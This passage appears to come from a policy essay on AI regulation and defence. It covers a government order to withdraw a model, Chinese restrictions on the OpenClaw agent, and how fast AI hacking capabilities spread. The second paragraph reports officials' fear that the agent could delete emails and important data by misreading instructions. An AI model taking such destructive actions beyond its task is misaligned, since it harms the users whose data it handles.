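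Their April essay warned that an unprepared government might regulate harshly and badly. Eight weeks later, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw a model. This supports the prediction less than it appears to, because the government already had people testing models. It lacked a published standard for restricting models, and hiring more testers would not have supplied one.

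Chinese regulators showed that existing powers can sometimes be enough. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. Officials warned that it might delete emails and important data by misinterpreting instructions, and they soon restricted its use at state-owned firms and government agencies. They could act quickly because the state was restricting its own organizations. Removing the program from everyone else's computers would have been much harder.

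The speed at which AI capabilities spread is also a problem for the resilience argument. If a dangerous hacking ability becomes freely available within months, hospitals and power companies have only those months to repair their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access, as OpenAI did with Astra's advanced hacking abilities, may help in the short run. But the delay is useful only if defenders fix flaws quickly enough. GPT-6 Cyber alone helped to exploit hundreds of previously unknown Linux flaws, and each fix has to reach every affected machine.
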